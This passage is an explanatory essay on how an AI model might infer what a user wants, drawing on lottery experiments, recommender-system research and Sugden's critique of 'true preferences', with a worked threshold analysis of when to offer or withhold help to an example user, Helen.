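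In one pair, the better lottery offered a 42% chance of €9 and the worse one a 38% chance. Both also offered a 20% chance of €30. A single random number decided both lotteries, and in a fifth of cases the better one would pay nothing when the worse one would have paid €30. Someone who dreads that kind of regret might sensibly choose the worse lottery.

There were 948 cases to classify, one for each of 237 people on each of four rules. In 59% of them, the person never broke the rule, either in their first choices or after a chance to revise them. Another 25% were violations with a clear meaning. In about 70% of these, people kept their choices and rejected the rule, and in the other 30% they corrected their choices and accepted it.

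Together, Herweg and colleagues' figures and Nielsen and Rehbeck's show that the share of "mistakes" depends heavily on whether the person can see a reason for what she did. An assistant that shows Helen her record should therefore let her explain her choices as well as apologize for them. The figures don't show whether most violations in everyday life are deliberate or mistaken, partly because Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries in which regret could justify breaking the rules.

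An AI should also not read too much into a refusal to choose. People left more than a third of conflicts unresolved in the original study, and some were probably tired. In a version that charged $1 for rejecting a rule, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last. Revising a lottery choice also takes only one click. Helen could click "I'll go tomorrow" just as easily and then not go.

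### Clicks and stated wishes

A *recommender system* selects the videos that Helen watches in the evening. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that many papers treat recommendation as showing people what they are most likely to engage with, and assume that people also find this most rewarding. A system built on that assumption would treat Helen's evening viewing as proof that she wants more videos.

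Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model users with inconsistent preferences. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The impulsive side keeps watching as long as the next item is tempting, and the considered side decides only when it isn't.

In a simplified example, suppose Helen opens the app for one useful video, which is worth 3 points to her considered side. Each further video takes away half a point, because she would rather be doing something else. She stops at the first video that doesn't tempt her.

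| Chance that the next video tempts her | Average videos per visit | Value to her considered side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 10 | −1.5 |

A company that measures success by videos watched will keep making the feed more tempting, and its figures will keep improving. But at 90%, Helen would be better off never opening the app. If her considered side notices this, she deletes the app, and her viewing drops from ten videos a visit to none. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also produces users who watch more and more and then suddenly quit.

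Long visits aren't always a bad sign. If every video were worth a point to Helen's considered side, she might also watch ten and be glad she did. She watches the same number in both cases, so the system needs other evidence to tell them apart.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) propose using an explicit statement as an *anchor* for interpreting everything else a user does. For example, Twitter users could ask to see a kind of item less often. Few did, but such a request is fairly direct evidence of what a user values. The method uses these rare requests to work out what common actions, such as clicking, imply about what users value.

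Suppose people never press "see less often" for videos they value, and press it for 10% of the videos they don't value. If they press it for 40 of 1,000 videos they clicked on, about 400 of those videos were unwanted. If they press it for 80 of 1,000 videos they scrolled past, about 800 were unwanted. So there is a 60% chance that a person valued a video they clicked on, and a 20% chance that they valued one they scrolled past. Without the 10% figure, the system could still infer that videos people scrolled past were twice as likely to be unwanted as videos they clicked on.

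In this simple form, the method requires that people press the button only for things they don't value, and that their chance of pressing it for such things does not depend on whether they clicked, watched or scrolled past.

Helen could easily break both conditions. She might press "see less often" on an exercise reminder because it makes her feel guilty, even though she wants to keep getting reminders. She is also least likely to press it when a video has absorbed her. Suppose she watches 1,000 videos to the end and doesn't value 700 of them, but presses the button for only seven of those 700, or 1%. A system that assumes she presses it for 10% of the videos she doesn't value will estimate that there were only 70. The anchor then fails for videos that exploit weak self-control, because the weakness that keeps her watching also keeps her from pressing the button.

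Some field evidence suggests that what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts that its engagement-based ranking showed users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Users did not prefer the political posts from the engagement-based ranking. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of their own side's views. The audit can't rule out that some users said they disliked angry posts because that is the respectable answer. Asking them in private, or letting them choose next week's feed in advance, would help settle this.

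### Is there a true preference to find?

So far, the assistant has been looking for what Helen really wants behind what she says and does. Sugden (2022) argues in *Debiasing or regularisation* that there may be no such underlying preference to find. A belief can be true or false because it can match the facts or fail to, but a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an event, so neither can be correct or incorrect. If Helen says yes in the morning and no in the evening, the evidence shows that her preference depends on the time of day. No observation supports calling one answer her true preference and the other a bias.

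He gives the example of someone who wins a competition and can take either €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. She might think of both options as gains, or she might feel that she already has the €100 and is deciding whether to risk it. Suppose losses count twice as much for her as gains. If she sees both options as gains, the gamble is worth €125 on average, so she takes it. If she feels she is risking her €100, the gamble is an even chance of gaining €150 or losing €100, which feels like losing €200. That averages −€25, so she refuses.

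Economists who want to correct her "bias" would make losses count the same as gains and conclude that she truly prefers the gamble. Sugden replies that neither way of seeing the prize is correct. The theory of rational choice requires her choices to fit together, but it doesn't determine which of the many consistent patterns is hers. She is also entitled to say that she has no firm preference and is happy to lean different ways in different settings.

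Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values can't be put on a common scale. When a person's preferences change or conflict between contexts, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to follow them. They propose that an AI assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

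One could reply to Sugden that some choices rest on false beliefs. The economist Douglas Bernheim calls a choice mistaken if the person relied on a description of the options that contradicts their own information, and would choose differently with the right description. Sugden accepts that beliefs can be wrong, but doubts that an observer can usually tell which description a person acted on. For example, people in lottery experiments read the exact probabilities on the screen and still choose as if they were different. Sugden's answer is strong for lotteries but weaker for Helen, who can say that she thought the free class cost £15.

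Nielsen and Rehbeck offer another reply, since their participants often corrected themselves without anyone telling them which choice was wrong. But a corrected choice is still made in a particular setting. The researchers acknowledge that they assume it reflects what the person wants better than the original did, because she made it with more information. This normative assumption is reasonable, and by the same standard, the choices people stood by in Herweg and colleagues' experiment would also count as what they wanted.

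The objection also applies more to some of the seven explanations than to others. The woman with arthritis wants the pickles whether she is asked in the morning or the evening, and whether the jar is described as full or unopened. If Helen gives everyone the same answer for months and starts swimming as soon as her knee allows it, even a sceptic about true preferences can agree that she was unable rather than unwilling. Sugden's argument is strongest against claims about weak self-control, because there the assistant has to side with one of a person's wishes against another.

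Sugden describes a method called *regularisation* for decision-makers who must act before the philosophy is settled. He reconstructs it from earlier work on health care by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. The decision-maker describes how a person chooses, inconsistencies included, and then adjusts the description until it is consistent enough to act on. In the prize example, that might mean counting losses the same as gains. The calculation is the same as the one that "corrects" her bias, but the decision-maker presents the adjustment as his own judgement and makes no claim about her true preferences. Sugden thinks this could suit a financial adviser whose client wants a sensible plan but hasn't worked one out herself. He finds the method defensible, though he favours a more radical approach that looks at people's opportunities instead of their welfare.

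The difference mainly affects what an assistant should tell people. If it blocks Helen's videos on Tuesday evening, it could say that it is following the plan she made on Sunday and that she can change it. It shouldn't tell her that blocking them is what she really wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention ways to represent incomplete preferences, such as giving an outcome a range of values instead of one number. An assistant could then act on its own only when the same action is best for every value in the range, and otherwise leave the decision to Helen. A good assistant by their standard would still have to find out whether Helen has a bad knee or doesn't care for exercise, because it would treat the two cases differently.

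### Unwanted help and withheld help

The assistant may have to act while more than one explanation is still possible. It could then give Helen help she doesn't want because it mistook unwillingness for inability, or withhold help she does want because it made the opposite mistake.

Let P be the probability that Helen wants to exercise and something is preventing her. Suppose help gains her G points if that is so, and loses her L points if she doesn't want it. Helping is then better on average when

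P × G > (1 − P) × L, or equivalently P > L / (G + L)

The numbers below are only for illustration:

| What the assistant could do | Gain if she wants it | Loss if she doesn't | Worth doing if P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the free class once | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Book a place that she can cancel | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Block her videos until she has been out | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Sign her up for a year at a gym | 5 | 20 | 80% |

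With P at 40%, the assistant should mention the class and book a place, but it shouldn't block her videos or sign a contract. It can do this without first deciding whether she is unable or unwilling. If it applied a single verdict to every action, it would either withhold a useful reminder or commit her to a year of payments.

A reversible action limits the loss from a wrong guess. If Helen could leave the gym after a month, a wrong guess might lose her 2 points instead of 20, and the threshold would fall from 80% to 29%. The assistant would also learn more from seeing her cancel the place it booked than from watching her stay at home for another month. But she has to notice the booking and find it easy to cancel. Otherwise she may keep it for the same reasons she keeps watching videos.

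Withholding help from Helen is safe only if she knows that the help exists and can ask for it before it is too late to be useful. After an operation on her knee, for example, a few weeks without exercise might leave it permanently stiff. Suppose prompt help would gain her 20 points and an unwanted appointment would lose her 1. The assistant should then book the appointment even if there is only a 5% chance that she wants it.

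People are also more likely to complain about unwanted help than about missing help. Suppose an assistant gives unwanted help to 100 people and withholds wanted help from another 100. If 80% of the first group complain, but only 10% of the second notice the missing help and complain, the developers will receive 80 complaints about the first error and 10 about the second. If they then adjust the assistant to reduce complaints, it will learn to judge more people unwilling, even though it was making both errors equally often.

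If an assistant sends Helen a week of unwanted reminders every time she mentions something she would like to do, she may stop mentioning such things. The assistant would then lose its best evidence about what she wants but can't manage.

If Helen has no settled preference about exercise, her wish is neither blocked nor absent, so neither error quite describes what could go wrong. A trial class would let her find out whether she likes exercise, whereas a year's contract would make the decision for her. If she went along with the contract, the assistant might later count her attendance as proof that it had been right.
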